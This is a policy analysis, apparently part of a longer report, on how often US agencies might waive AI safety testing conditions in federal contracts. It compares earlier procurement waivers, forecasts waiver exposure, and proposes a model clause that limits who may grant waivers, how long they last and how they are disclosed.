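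Deviations can add requirements quickly. For example, an executive order on diversity programs at federal contractors appeared in the Federal Register on March 31, 2026. The FAR Council added a matching clause to its model text on April 20, and four days later the Department of Health and Human Services told its contracting staff to use it (HHS, 2026). An administration that wanted an AI safety condition could probably have one in new contracts within a month, and a later administration could remove it just as fast.

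The same overhaul makes it harder for parts of an agency to set their own stricter rules. Koses's memo cites an OMB instruction to minimize regulations unless they are based in a statute or executive order, essential to sound procurement, or in line with the FAR Council's model text. The memo also requires GSA's individual offices to cancel their mandatory purchasing policies within 60 days, although they may keep revised versions for optional use. An office that wanted to require safety tests for every AI purchase would have to persuade GSA's central policy office to adopt the requirement.

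Officers may add new GSA terms to existing contracts "with appropriate consideration", which means the government normally has to give the company something in return. A busy officer therefore has a reason to leave an old AI contract alone until it ends. GSA planned to include the clause in the November 6 update of its Multiple Award Schedule, a large program of standing contracts with commercial suppliers. If the update adds the clause to existing schedule contracts, far fewer old contracts will lack it than the officers' discretion suggests.

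Agencies may also be able to buy the same model elsewhere. According to Will, some companies warned that they might have to seek government business outside GSA if the terms were too burdensome. They had an interest in making that threat, and selling through GSA is convenient. But if a company sells its chatbot both through GSA and directly to a department, the department can choose the contract without the clause. That purchase needs no waiver and would not appear in any count of GSA's contracts.

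### If a condition does not mention waivers

Even if a bill or regulation that requires safety testing does not mention waivers, agencies could use class deviations to avoid many parts of it that are not based on a statute or executive order.

A requirement in a statute is the hardest to escape. Suppose Congress passes a law, perhaps in a defense authorization act, that bars agencies from buying a "frontier model" unless its developer has tested it for dangerous abilities. The law has no waiver clause and tells the FAR Council to write the contract terms. The Council adds a rule that developers must submit their test results 30 days before delivery. An agency could not use a deviation to buy an untested frontier model, but it could probably deviate from the 30-day rule, because that rule came from the Council rather than the statute. The agency might also avoid the requirement by deciding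 that the model it wants is not a frontier model.

If the whole requirement is in the FAR, a class deviation can remove all of it. The Department of Commerce used this power, now in section 1.304 of the overhauled FAR, to replace the text of all 53 parts at once. The new Part 1 also begins with a "mission first" message. This is a principle rather than a standard for granting waivers, but an official could cite it to drop a safety test that was delaying an urgent purchase.

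A proposal that gives someone a waiver power should also specify whether that person can delegate it. Under GSA's new regulation, officials can delegate any authority unless the text states otherwise, so a power that seems to belong to a senior official could pass to someone much closer to the purchase. The defense limit on arbitration agreements rules out such delegation.

A requirement in an executive order is less secure than one in a statute, because the president can revoke the order at any time and agencies can often decide how much of it to put into their contracts. A July 2025 order still requires agencies to buy only LLMs that follow its "unbiased AI principles." Tillipman told Will that the order limited how far GSA could go. GSA nevertheless cut the list of principles from its clause, although contractors must provide documents and testing methods related to them if the government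 asks.

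## How often would AI safety conditions be waived?

Officials would probably seldom waive an AI safety condition for ordinary office software, but would do so much more often where the military or cyber defenders depend on one developer's newest model. This forecast assumes that the condition has the force of law and includes both the testing and framework duties, and that a senior official can grant national-security waivers. Agencies might never need to waive a weaker condition, because they could avoid it in easier ways.

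### Features that go with heavy waiver use

The table rates nine cases. "Substitutes" means compliant sources for what the agency needed, "cost" means the cost of complying by the deadline, and "urgency" means the harm from waiting. The ratings are rough judgments made with the outcomes already known.

| Case | Substitutes | Cost | Urgency | Who may waive | Visibility | Waiver use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
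| Section 889, low-risk defense supplies | Probably many | High | High | DNI | Medium | Heavy |
| Section 889, work abroad | None in some countries | Very high | Medium | DNI | Low | Narrow but long |
| Buy American, single purchases | Few for the goods concerned | High | Mostly low | Senior contracting official, after White House review | High, except for cost waivers | Many waivers, little spending |
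| Arbitration limit | Many | Low | Low | Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense | High | None known |
| Tax-inversion ban | Many | High | Low | Agency head | Low | No public count |
| Specialty metals in the F-35 | None at first | High | High | Pentagon's head of acquisition | Medium | Repeated |
| AI safeguards, 2024 deadline | Few | High | High | OMB | Medium | Heavy, as extensions |
| AI safeguards, 2026 deadline | Few | Medium | Medium | Agency's chief AI officer | High | One known |
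| Pentagon's ban on Claude | Few at first, several later | High | High | Pentagon's chief information officer | Low | None confirmed |

Waivers tend to be used heavily or repeatedly when the need is urgent and complying in time would be costly. Both conditions held for the low-risk defense supplies, the F-35 magnets and the 2024 AI extensions. They also held for the ban on Claude, but the department's leaders wanted the supplier gone and had allowed six months for the change.

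The rank of the official who can grant a waiver matters less. The Director of National Intelligence and the Pentagon's head of acquisition are very senior, and both granted broad or repeated waivers. Chief AI officers have lower rank and have granted almost none, probably because their agencies had easier ways to avoid the safeguards.

The defense supplies and the 2024 extensions both involved a new rule that applied to things agencies were already buying or using. Agencies would therefore probably need most waivers of an AI safety condition in its first year, unless it applied only to new contracts.

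### Can developers comply before bidding?

A developer that has finished its tests before an agency invites bids doesn't need a waiver. It can also use the same results for every contract, so the cost per contract falls as it sells more. Suppose, for illustration, that a full round of tests costs $4 million. That would be 2 percent of $200 million, the maximum value of Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon. For a small developer whose only federal contract is worth $2 million, the tests would cost twice the contract's value. Such companies would have a good reason to ask for waivers, but they would account for little of the government's AI use.

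The largest developers already cooperate with some government testing. In May 2026 the Department of Commerce announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Axios also reported that the companies saw cooperation as a way to avoid harsher measures, so they could become less willing to cooperate if those measures seemed less likely.

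The harder problem is that developers release major models every few months. A framework can stay in place between releases, but each new model needs new tests. Even if a developer always finishes its tests, the results could arrive a month too late for an agency that wants the model in the week it comes out, so the agency may ask for a waiver.

### How far behind is the next-best model?

Officials who ask for a waiver will often argue that no other model can do the job, which is hard to defend at present for general work. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that in October 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 53 each. If the leading model had lacked its safety tests, an agency could have used either of two American rivals that scored only slightly lower.

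Open-weight models are a further fallback, and anyone can test them without the developer's help. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. The American figure is more relevant because federal limits on foreign AI would rule out Kimi for many purchases.

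An agency that used Ergo in December therefore had a model about as capable as the best public model in early June. If that was good enough in June for the agency's work, such as summarizing benefits files correctly, it will usually be good enough in December. The exception is an agency whose opponents are also improving, such as a cyber defender that needs a model that can keep up with the attackers' models.

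The lag may also be longer than Raschka's index suggests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, possibly because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. An agency's own tasks are more like a private benchmark, so its staff might notice a bigger gap than public scores suggest.

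The UK government's AI Security Institute compared the cybersecurity abilities of open-weight models with those of older closed ones. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months for October 2026. The open-weight models in both comparisons are Chinese, so an American agency's open-weight fallback may be further behind.

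### Switching can take longer than catching up

Benchmarks don't measure the time an agency needs to approve and install another model. The Star's *Trump signs AI memo addressing issues in Anthropic-Pentagon feud* (2026) noted that Anthropic was for a long time the only vendor approved for classified military use. Even an equally capable rival model could have been unavailable to a commander.

In March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, expected to need more than a month to begin replacing Anthropic's products in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). His statement supports the earlier anonymous report that the military was using Claude in those operations.

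Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models by September 10 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work on Palantir's intelligence system, Maven, had moved months earlier. In October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

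Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Sankar and Michael both had reasons to make the change sound easy, since Palantir sells the system and Michael had led the dispute with Anthropic. But even if the move was harder than they said, the department took no more than about seven months to replace a model it had relied on in combat. The claim that there was "no alternative" was probably true for some systems in March, but it was much less true by September.

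Michael also told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, gave national security agencies 120 days to update their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. Having more vendors should reduce the need for waivers, because an agency can switch when one model lacks the required test results. But the emphasis on speed could increase that need, because an agency rushing to install every new model has less time to wait for results.

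### Two waivers out of forty

Suppose that 40 contracts fall under an AI safety condition for a year, and officials waive it for two of them. Those two cover the most popular models and carry 60 percent of use. Officials have waived the condition for 5 percent of the contracts, but waiver exposure depends on how long the waivers last:

| Length of both waivers | Contracts with a waiver | Waiver exposure |
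|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 5% | 60% |
| 6 months | 5% | 30% |
| 3 months | 5% | 15% |
| 1 month | 5% | 5% |

The share of contracts waived can also overstate exposure. If officials waived the condition all year for the ten smallest contracts, which together carried 4 percent of use, they would excuse a quarter of the contracts, but exposure would be only 4 percent.

By Raschka's measure, a waiver of three to six months would give open-weight models about enough time to catch up with today's leader. But the leading developer may have released a better model by then, and the agency can use the same argument to justify another waiver. Each six-month waiver looks temporary when an official signs it, but two in a row produce the same 60 percent exposure as one year-long waiver.

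### Civilian office use

If at least three large developers comply, civilian agencies should rarely need waivers for office work. After the first year, waivers would probably cover no more than a few percent of contracts, and exposure would probably stay below 10 percent.

Agencies would have several good substitutes, and most office work can wait a few weeks for test results. The newest model may also matter less than the software around it. One defense official told Vincent that someone using Claude at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents or use AI inside an inbox. An agency could gain more by adding those features than by getting a waiver for a slightly better model.

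The first year could be much worse if the condition applied at once to systems already in use. OMB's extensions covered 91 percent of the flagged AI uses in December 2024, and a similar rush of extensions would raise exposure well above half for some months.

The forecast would also be wrong if the main supplier of an agency's office software did not comply. An agency can replace a chatbot fairly easily, but not the word processor, email and file storage connected to it. A single waiver could then cover most of the agency's staff.

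### Cyber defense

Cyber defenders would probably request at least one waiver in any year when a developer releases a model clearly better than its rivals at finding software flaws. They have a strong argument for speed, because a defender who waits for months may face attackers who have downloaded a capable model for free. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

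The government has already put this need ahead of a restriction at least once, when the National Security Agency (NSA) used Anthropic's Mythos despite the ban, according to two sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). NSPM-11 later created a formal waiver for such cases. It directs agencies to end national security contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, one of which is that no company should be able to block or disable AI the military depends on. The president's advisers apparently expected to need waivers when they wrote this rule, because agency heads can make exceptions of up to a year for operational needs, testing, sharing threat intelligence and other critical work. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026) read this clause as allowing the NSA to keep using Mythos.

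But even a strong need may not be enough. Parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 less than three weeks after Trump signed the memorandum, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Exposure over the year would be between 10 and 30 percent if the favored model handled about 60 percent of cyber defense use, as in the example of the 40 contracts, and its tests were finished two to six months after delivery. Exposure would be lower if developers could run the required tests before release, which seems feasible for companies that already work with government testers. Most of these waivers would then delay the tests by a few weeks rather than remove the duty to run them.

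### Classified military use

Exposure in classified military use could exceed half in the first year of a safety condition. It could later fall toward the level forecast for cyber defense if the department keeps several approved suppliers. This forecast is the least certain, because the public would see few of the waivers.

Refusing a waiver for an AI system can have serious consequences. The Pentagon's ban on Claude applied to systems for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare, according to CBS News. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, wrote that she alone could grant exemptions. An official in her position would find it hard to refuse a waiver if that meant shutting down a working system because the developer's paperwork was late.

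The military might seldom waive the tests themselves, because it has its own reasons to want them. The White House memorandum requires testing and evaluation of AI across the national security agencies. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes this as a departure from earlier guidance. But a test of whether a targeting system works reliably may not show whether the same model could help someone build a biological weapon. The department would probably be less patient with tests for that kind of danger, with deadlines, and with a framework that might lead a developer to withhold a model.

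Some of the relief could also come from later deadlines rather than waivers. Hegseth's original six-month deadline for removing Claude was August 27, and Davies's March memo moved it to September 2. A second memo on April 2 restarted the 180-day period, moving the deadline to September 29, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The second memo came a week after a court had blocked most of the orders against Anthropic, and it dropped the description of the company as an unacceptable risk, so the lawsuit may explain the new date. Whatever the reason, the whole department got 33 days beyond Hegseth's date without a waiver.

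The main evidence against forecasting frequent waivers is that the department replaced Claude without any publicly confirmed exemption. But its leaders had chosen that restriction themselves and were in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. They would probably accept less disruption to comply with a safety test that Congress had imposed.

### Objections to the comparison

Most of the older restrictions ban a product or a supplier, whereas a safety condition requires a developer to do something. A contractor in Egypt cannot remove Huawei equipment from the national telephone network, but an AI developer can test its own model. A duty to test should therefore need fewer waivers than a ban, other things being equal.

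The arbitration limit and the civilian AI safeguards are closer comparisons, because both require an organization to change its own conduct. They have almost no known waivers, which supports the low forecast for office use. But contracting officers left the arbitration clause out of most of the contracts in one survey, and agencies left many AI safeguards undocumented. Tests also vary in thoroughness, whereas equipment is either from Huawei or it isn't. An official who accepts a superficial test doesn't need a waiver, so waivers could be as rare as forecast even if AI systems are less safe than that suggests.

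The nine cases were not chosen at random, and they probably make waivers look more common than they are. The F-35 waivers and the ban on Claude are well known because they caused conflict, while a restriction that everyone obeys attracts little attention. The forecasts therefore rely on officials' reasons for granting or refusing relief, rather than on an average waiver rate across the cases. The pattern in those reasons could still be specific to these nine cases.

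The ban on products with certain Chinese chips, which takes effect in December 2027, will be a better test because it has no waiver record yet. Chips are hidden inside many products and are hard to replace quickly. If the pattern in the table is real, agencies should need many waivers in the first year, provided they check what they buy.

Secret waivers would bias the comparison in the other direction. USAID (2020) told its partners that several Section 889 waivers were pending and that it could not discuss them in detail before approval. Under NSPM-11, agency heads must report each exception to two White House assistants within 30 days, but the memorandum does not require them to tell Congress or the public.

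This problem is small for civilian AI, where agencies must publish their waivers, and large for classified use. If a third contract in the 40-contract example, with 10 percent of use, had a secret year-long waiver, the share of contracts with such waivers would rise from 5 to 7.5 percent, and exposure from 60 to 70 percent. The forecast for classified use could be off by far more than that, and outsiders would have no way to correct it.

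Administrations of both parties have granted waivers under pressure, despite their different priorities. Kendall excused the F-35's Chinese magnets under President Obama, and LaPlante did the same under President Biden. Ratcliffe exempted defense supplies from Section 889 during Trump's first term. The forecasts for urgent military and cyber needs should therefore hold reasonably well whoever is president.

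The forecast for office use depends more on politics. An administration that wanted the condition could refuse nearly every waiver, because agencies would have other models to choose from. One that opposed it could revoke the executive order or rescind the class deviation that imposed it, and would then need no waivers. Such an administration would have to use waivers only if the condition were in a statute, so a high waiver count might mean that the condition had survived because Congress put it into law.

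## Which drafting choices would limit waivers of AI safety conditions?

Agencies' demand explained waivers of the older restrictions better than the wording of the clauses did, and drafters can't change how badly an agency wants a particular AI model. But they can limit how long a waiver lasts, how much it covers and how easily officials can keep it secret. Shortening each waiver from a year to three months cuts the time a safety condition is waived by three-quarters, even if the number of waivers stays the same.

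### A statute to copy, with one repair

Congress combined several of these limits in a law on military barracks. *Covered military unaccompanied housing*, 10 U.S.C. § 2856a, controls when the armed services may house troops in rooms that fall below the Defense Department's standards. A base commander who wants a waiver must ask the secretary of their military department, such as the Secretary of the Army. The secretary may approve it only after exhausting every other option, including using privately owned military housing, splitting up units to fill acceptable rooms, and paying troops an allowance to live elsewhere. Neither official may delegate the task. The waiver ends after 15 months, and the secretary may not renew it.

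Each year the Secretary of Defense must send Congress and the head of GAO the number of waivers, a plan with dates for fixing the rooms, and the estimated cost. Congress created this procedure in December 2023 and set all existing waivers to end the following March, so commanders could not keep relying on them.

Congress apparently expected some secretaries to get around the ban on renewals by issuing a new waiver when the old one ran out, because the annual report must include a strategy for dealing with whatever leads commanders to request "consecutive waivers". An AI clause should ban replacements as well as renewals. The time limit has also proved easy to change. Congress lengthened it from nine months to 15 a year later, according to the U.S. Code's amendment notes.

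No count of the waivers seems to be public, so it is hard to tell whether the law has worked. MOAA, an association of military officers, argued in 2025 that the department should publish its barracks reports. Some barracks are still in poor condition. MOAA's *Some Barracks ‘Chronically Neglected’ Due to $285 Billion in Maintenance Backlogs* describes a later GAO finding that the department does not request all the maintenance money its own model recommends. A strict waiver clause would not fund AI testers, just as it does not fund barracks repairs.

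### The case for a broad power

Barron and Rakoff argue that a broad waiver power can improve a law, because officials can replace an outdated rule without waiting for Congress. Their argument applies well to AI, where a test for dangerous abilities that Congress wrote into law in 2026 could be useless by 2028. A developer with a better test should be able to use it.

However, the waiver clauses they admire require applicants to prove a lot. The No Child Left Behind Act let the Secretary of Education waive most of its requirements for up to four years, but it barred waivers of ten kinds of provision, including civil rights rules, and allowed an extension only if the waiver had been effective. Under the Affordable Care Act, a state that wants to replace parts of the federal health insurance scheme must offer coverage at least as comprehensive and affordable, to a comparable number of people,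 without adding to the federal deficit.

Their example of bad drafting is the REAL ID Act of 2005. It gave the Secretary of Homeland Security "sole discretion" to waive any legal requirement that he or she considered an obstacle to quickly building a fence on the Mexican border. The department used this power to waive more than thirty statutes, and courts could hear only constitutional challenges.

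*Negative Lawmaking Delegations* (Kitchen 2013) questions whether officials may ever cancel a statute's effect on their own. Barron and Rakoff reply that Congress can grant this power if it does so explicitly, and lower courts upheld even the fence waivers. Barron and Rakoff add that a waiver should normally serve the same purpose as the law, and that Congress should say so if it intends another purpose. An AI safety condition would need such a statement, because waiving it for an urgent mission would temporarily put another purpose ahead of safety.

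A drafter should therefore create one power to accept a developer's own test and another to grant waivers. A developer whose test is at least as good as the required one could ask an official to accept it, and the acceptance would need no time limit, since the public loses nothing. Only a developer without adequate results would need a waiver, and the limits below apply to those waivers.

ACUS also supports accepting equivalent conduct. It advises agencies to write rules that do not routinely need waivers, publish their standards for granting them, and treat similar parties alike. Equal treatment matters in a market with few developers, where a waiver gives one of them an advantage over rivals that delayed their sales to finish testing. But this advice is much weaker than the barracks law, because ACUS asks agencies only to announce how long a waiver lasts, "even if indefinite", and to "consider"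 asking for public comments.

### Who decides, and what they must prove

Congress could limit waivers by barring a senior official from delegating the power to grant them. The *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill that Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March, would let the Secretary of Defense waive its limits on autonomous weapons "without delegation". One person can consider only so many requests, and the public knows whom to blame. But a senior official may still grant broad waivers, as the DNI did when waiving Section 889 for defense purchases. A ban on delegation also causes delay, and a busy secretary may sign whatever the staff prepares.

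The legal test would limit waivers more if it required the official to say what harm would occur without the waiver. A test based on serving national security interests excludes very little, because almost any good AI model serves those interests in some way.

Recent texts on military AI use several versions of this test. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons lets officials waive the normal review for an "urgent military need", according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defense authorization act. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee in June 2026 would require an "imminent threat" to national security.

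| | Barracks law | Autonomous weapons directive | AI Guardrails Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of a military department, personally | Deputy Secretary of Defense | Secretary of Defense, personally |
| Test | All housing options exhausted | "Urgent military need" | Extraordinary circumstances require it, and the system errs no more often than trained people |
| Time limit | 15 months, no renewal | None, but the notice must give an expected duration | One year, renewable |
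| Notice to Congress | Annual report | Within 30 days | Within 5 days |

The bill's comparison with human error is the most useful idea in the table because it requires testing the system, so an official who skipped the tests could not honestly certify the result. The directive's terms may have changed since Basumallik and colleagues described them, because in June President Trump ordered an update within 90 days.

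An official can still meet a demanding test by copying its wording, as the Anthropic designation showed. The barracks law makes this harder by naming the alternatives. An AI clause could do the same by requiring the official to explain why the agency cannot use an earlier model that has passed its tests, buy a tested model from another company, or wait for the test results.

Unico's successful protest over the dam valves is some evidence that such a requirement can work. Meeting it takes time, so in an emergency the official should be able to write a short explanation first and complete the record later.

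### One model, one use, a short time

A waiver should name the model, the use and the contract. *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes a similar limit, under which the secretary can waive the Pentagon's ban on DeepSeek and other covered foreign AI only case by case. The 2022 F-35 waiver was even narrower, covering 126 aircraft and one part.

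AI models change more often than fighter jets do. If a waiver covers only one version of a model, an agency might need another after every minor update. But if it covers a whole product line, the developer could replace the model with a much more dangerous one under the same waiver. The AI Guardrails Act addresses this by requiring a new notice to Congress when a system's algorithms, missions or operating environment differ substantially from those already waived. An AI safety clause could require a new waiver when the same kind of change occurs. Someone would still have to judge what "substantially" means, and narrow waivers would increase the total number of waivers even if exposure fell.

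Automatic expiry most clearly limits exposure, but the limit must also apply to the next waiver request. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Pentagon must tell Congress how long it expects an autonomous weapons waiver to last, but need not update Congress if it extends the waiver. They recommend requiring such updates.

For AI, the limit on waivers should apply to the use as well as the model, or an agency could get a new waiver for each new release. The clause should also require the agency to stop using the model when the waiver ends.

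A hard limit on waivers will sometimes force an agency to switch off a useful system. The threat of a shutdown also puts pressure on the developer, as the halt in F-35 deliveries probably did on Honeywell.

### Safeguards in the meantime

An AI waiver should require a phase-out plan, as agency-head waivers from Section 889 did. The plan should set a deadline for each missing test and name a tested model the agency will use if the developer is late. Drafters should make the plan part of the contract so the agency can withhold payment if the developer misses a deadline.

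Temporary safeguards can reduce the risk until then. The AI Guardrails Act would require the Pentagon to describe how operators can switch a system off, how staff will monitor it, and where and when they will use it. An agency with an untested language model could restrict it to named staff, log their queries, and keep it off other networks.

These measures limit what can go wrong at the agency, but they can't protect the developer's other customers or reveal whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. The agency should therefore run whatever quick tests it can before switching the model on. Safeguards also cost money and make the model less useful, which should discourage agencies from asking for a waiver they don't need.

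### Who finds out, and when

The defense limit on arbitration agreements requires notice 15 business days before award. *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office, describes a similar rule for the military's riskiest uses of AI. Congress would receive notice 15 days before deployment, or up to 48 hours afterward in extraordinary circumstances.

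This two-speed design suits AI, because a cyber defender can't always wait two weeks. Notice after the fact is still useful, but Congress then learns of the waiver only after the agency has begun relying on the model. We don't know how often advance notice stops a waiver, because the Pentagon is not known to have issued any waivers under the arbitration rule.

Notifying Congress of a waiver does not make it public, as the barracks reports show. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires unclassified notices of autonomous weapons waivers, with a classified annex if necessary, but the notices go to committees, not the public. An AI clause should require the agency to publish its waiver notices. It should also list what the agency must always publish, because an official with sole control over the annex could put everything in it. Even for a classified system, the agency could disclose that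 a waiver exists, which duty it lifts and when it ends.

Publishing a detailed waiver notice could reveal to an attacker which agency runs an untested model. Publication also invites political attacks, which can deter sensible waivers. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, Mitt Romney's campaign accused President Obama of gutting the welfare law when his administration offered states waivers in 2012.

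Central review would add a check before a waiver decision. The Made in America Office plays this role for domestic purchasing, though its effect is unclear. A reviewer of AI waivers would need technical staff who can judge the proposed safeguards, so the government's own model testers would be a better choice than a general purchasing office. The reviewer would also need enough staff, because an overworked one will either delay urgent requests or approve them without much thought. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee wants the Pentagon's operational testing office to check autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

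Finally, an AI clause should require an audit of the annual waiver report. The barracks law sends its annual report to the head of GAO but does not require an audit. When GAO examined Buy American waivers, it found duplicates, missing waivers and wrong entries. The AI clause should also require the report to list refused requests and give each waiver's length and share of use, so that readers can calculate exposure. An audit would come too late to stop a bad waiver, and auditors would need access to classified systems.

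### Effect at other agencies

The clause should specify whether a waiver applies to other contracts, because the Section 889 statute did not, and QED Group had to go to court to find out. The safest rule is that a waiver covers only the contract it names. A second agency that wants the same untested model would then have to make its own finding, since an emergency at a cyber defense unit doesn't show that another agency needs the model.

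This means more paperwork, especially for a small developer that sells to several agencies. The agencies could share test results and safeguard plans, so that only the findings about need and alternatives would have to be written anew. The clause should also say that a waiver at one agency doesn't disqualify the developer from other contracts for models that have passed their tests. Otherwise a developer might refuse to help in an emergency.

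### A core that nobody can waive

Some laws bar officials from waiving certain duties. When Congress ordered uniform design standards for barracks, it gave the military services two years to comply and added that the requirement "may not be waived". The AI Guardrails Act would allow waivers of its limits on autonomous weapons, but not of its bans on AI launching nuclear weapons or on certain surveillance of people in the United States. The Senate committee's bill would also flatly ban letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

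The core of an AI safety condition should consist of duties that a developer can always perform quickly. Good candidates are publishing a safety framework, handing over test results the developer already has, and reporting serious incidents. None of these should delay an urgent purchase for long, so refusing a waiver would seldom harm the mission. The arbitration limit suggests that duties that are easy to meet lead to few waiver requests.

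Putting the full set of tests in the core would be a mistake, because if the military urgently needed a model that had not finished them, officials would look for another way around the rule or ask Congress to repeal it. Even a modest core may not be absolute, because a president could claim constitutional power to set it aside in wartime. ACUS's recommendations do not cover waivers based on such powers.

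### Would strict clauses push agencies toward other exits?

The main objection to these drafting choices is that officials who can't get a waiver will avoid the condition some other way. The relabelled AI systems and the inverted companies' old contracts are both evidence for this. A strict clause could make the waiver record look better while more untested models came into use.

The answer is to make the other exits at least as demanding as a waiver, and to count them in the same annual report.

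| Exit | Wording that would cover it | What the agency would report |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Duties depend on the model's abilities, whatever the agency uses it for; only the agency head can decide that a doubtful model is not covered | Every such decision, with reasons |
| Commercial exception | The condition covers models inside commercial software and services | Products and number of users |
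| Class deviation | No official may deviate from the condition | Contracts that lack the clause |
| Old contracts | Duties begin with the next order, option or extension | Contracts not yet covered, with dates |
| Superficial tests | Government testers set the minimum standard | Which tests the developer finished, and who ran them |
| Ignored breaches | The agency must stop using the model after a fixed period | Known breaches and how long they lasted |

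Definitions need particular care. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 orders assessments of the Pentagon's "major" AI systems, but Basumallik and colleagues note that the definition covers only systems with at least 500 users a year and excludes those used solely for research. The department's most powerful model could therefore fall outside the definition if only a small unit used it. A definition based on a model's abilities would avoid this, although the government would need to update it as models improve.

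Reporting rules can have similar gaps. OMB's guidance lets civilian agencies report common off-the-shelf AI in consolidated form because listing every use would be impracticable. That is sensible for an inventory of uses, but a safety condition applies to models. There are far fewer models than uses, so an agency could reasonably list each one.

No wording can prevent repeal. The best protection is a rule that agencies find workable, and scholars who argue for flexibility are right on this point. ACUS advises an agency that has approved many similar waivers to consider revising the rule. A statute could make this step mandatory, for example by requiring a public review whenever exposure passes 20 percent.

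Basumallik and colleagues suggest that if Congress writes detailed rules on autonomous weapons, it could make them expire after one or two years so that legislators have to revisit them. An expiry date is riskier for a safety condition than a trigger, because opponents could end the condition by doing nothing.

### A model clause

The following draft combines these choices. "Covered model" would have the ability-based definition described above, and the bracketed numbers are starting points for negotiation.

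> (a) An agency head may waive a testing duty for one covered model, one described use and one contract. The agency head may not delegate this power.
>
> (b) The agency head must find in writing that waiting for the test results would cause specific and serious harm to national security or human life. The finding must explain why an earlier tested model, another company's tested model or a delay would not prevent that harm.
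>
> (c) The contract must include temporary safeguards, a date for each missing test and a tested model to fall back on.
>
> (d) The waiver ends when the developer delivers adequate results, or after [90] days if that is sooner. If adequate results have not arrived by then, the agency must stop using the model. No official may renew the waiver, or grant another for the same use within [12] months.
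>
> (e) The agency must send the waiver to Congress and the government's AI testers [15] days before award. If the harm would come sooner, the agency must send it within [48] hours after award.
>
> (f) The agency must publish the duty waived, the reason, the safeguards and the dates. It may put sensitive details in a classified annex, but must always publish the duty and the dates.
>
> (g) The waiver does not apply to other contracts or other agencies.
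>
> (h) No official may deviate from this clause or waive the duties to publish a safety framework, hand over existing test results or report serious incidents.
>
> (i) Each year the agency must report to Congress and GAO every waiver, refusal and decision that a model is not covered, with its length and share of use. GAO must audit the report.

### Three requests under the clause

The first request comes from an agency whose network defenders discover an attack that exploits an unknown software flaw. A new model is much better at finding such flaws than anything they have, but its developer needs six more weeks to finish the tests. The defenders have tried the previous version and a rival model, and both failed.

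The agency head could approve this request the same day and notify Congress within 48 hours. Only the response team would use the model, on a separate network. If the model accounted for 60 percent of the agency's cyber defense use and the results arrived on time, exposure for the year would be about 7 percent. The clause would be hardest to accept if an even better model appeared in month eight, because it would forbid a second waiver for the same use. The defenders would have to wait for the new model's tests or persuade Congress to act. Some drafters may find that too harsh, but allowing a second waiver in every emergency would bring back the chain of temporary waivers.

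In the second case, an intelligence unit wants an untested model for a classified planning system. It says no other company's model is approved for its network, and the developer expects the missing tests to take five months. The agency head would have to identify harm to a particular operation; a general wish for better planning would not be enough. Even if the unit showed such harm, the waiver would end two months before the results arrived. In the meantime, the unit would need to get a tested rival model approved or help the developer test faster.

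The public would learn little more than that the agency had waived a particular test for 90 days. Only the committees and GAO could judge whether the claimed harm was real. The clause would limit the damage from a weak justification in classified work but do much less to prevent agencies from using one.

The third request arrives in September from an office that must commit $3 million by the end of the month or lose it. The office wants to buy a new chatbot whose test results are due in November. The agency head would have to refuse, because losing the money would be inconvenient but would not endanger national security or anyone's life, and the office could buy a tested model instead.

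A looser test might have allowed this request, since the end of the fiscal year was part of the case for the first Section 889 defense waiver. The office might also try to add the chatbot to an existing software subscription, so the condition has to cover models inside commercial products and new orders under existing contracts.

### What an agency can do alone

An agency can adopt many of these choices as its own policy, but a later head could remove them just as easily.

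| Choice | Can one agency adopt it? | What a statute would add |
|---|---|---|
| Senior official, harm test, proof of alternatives | Yes | The next agency head could not drop them |
| Limits on model, use and time; safeguards | Yes, in its own contracts | The same limits everywhere |
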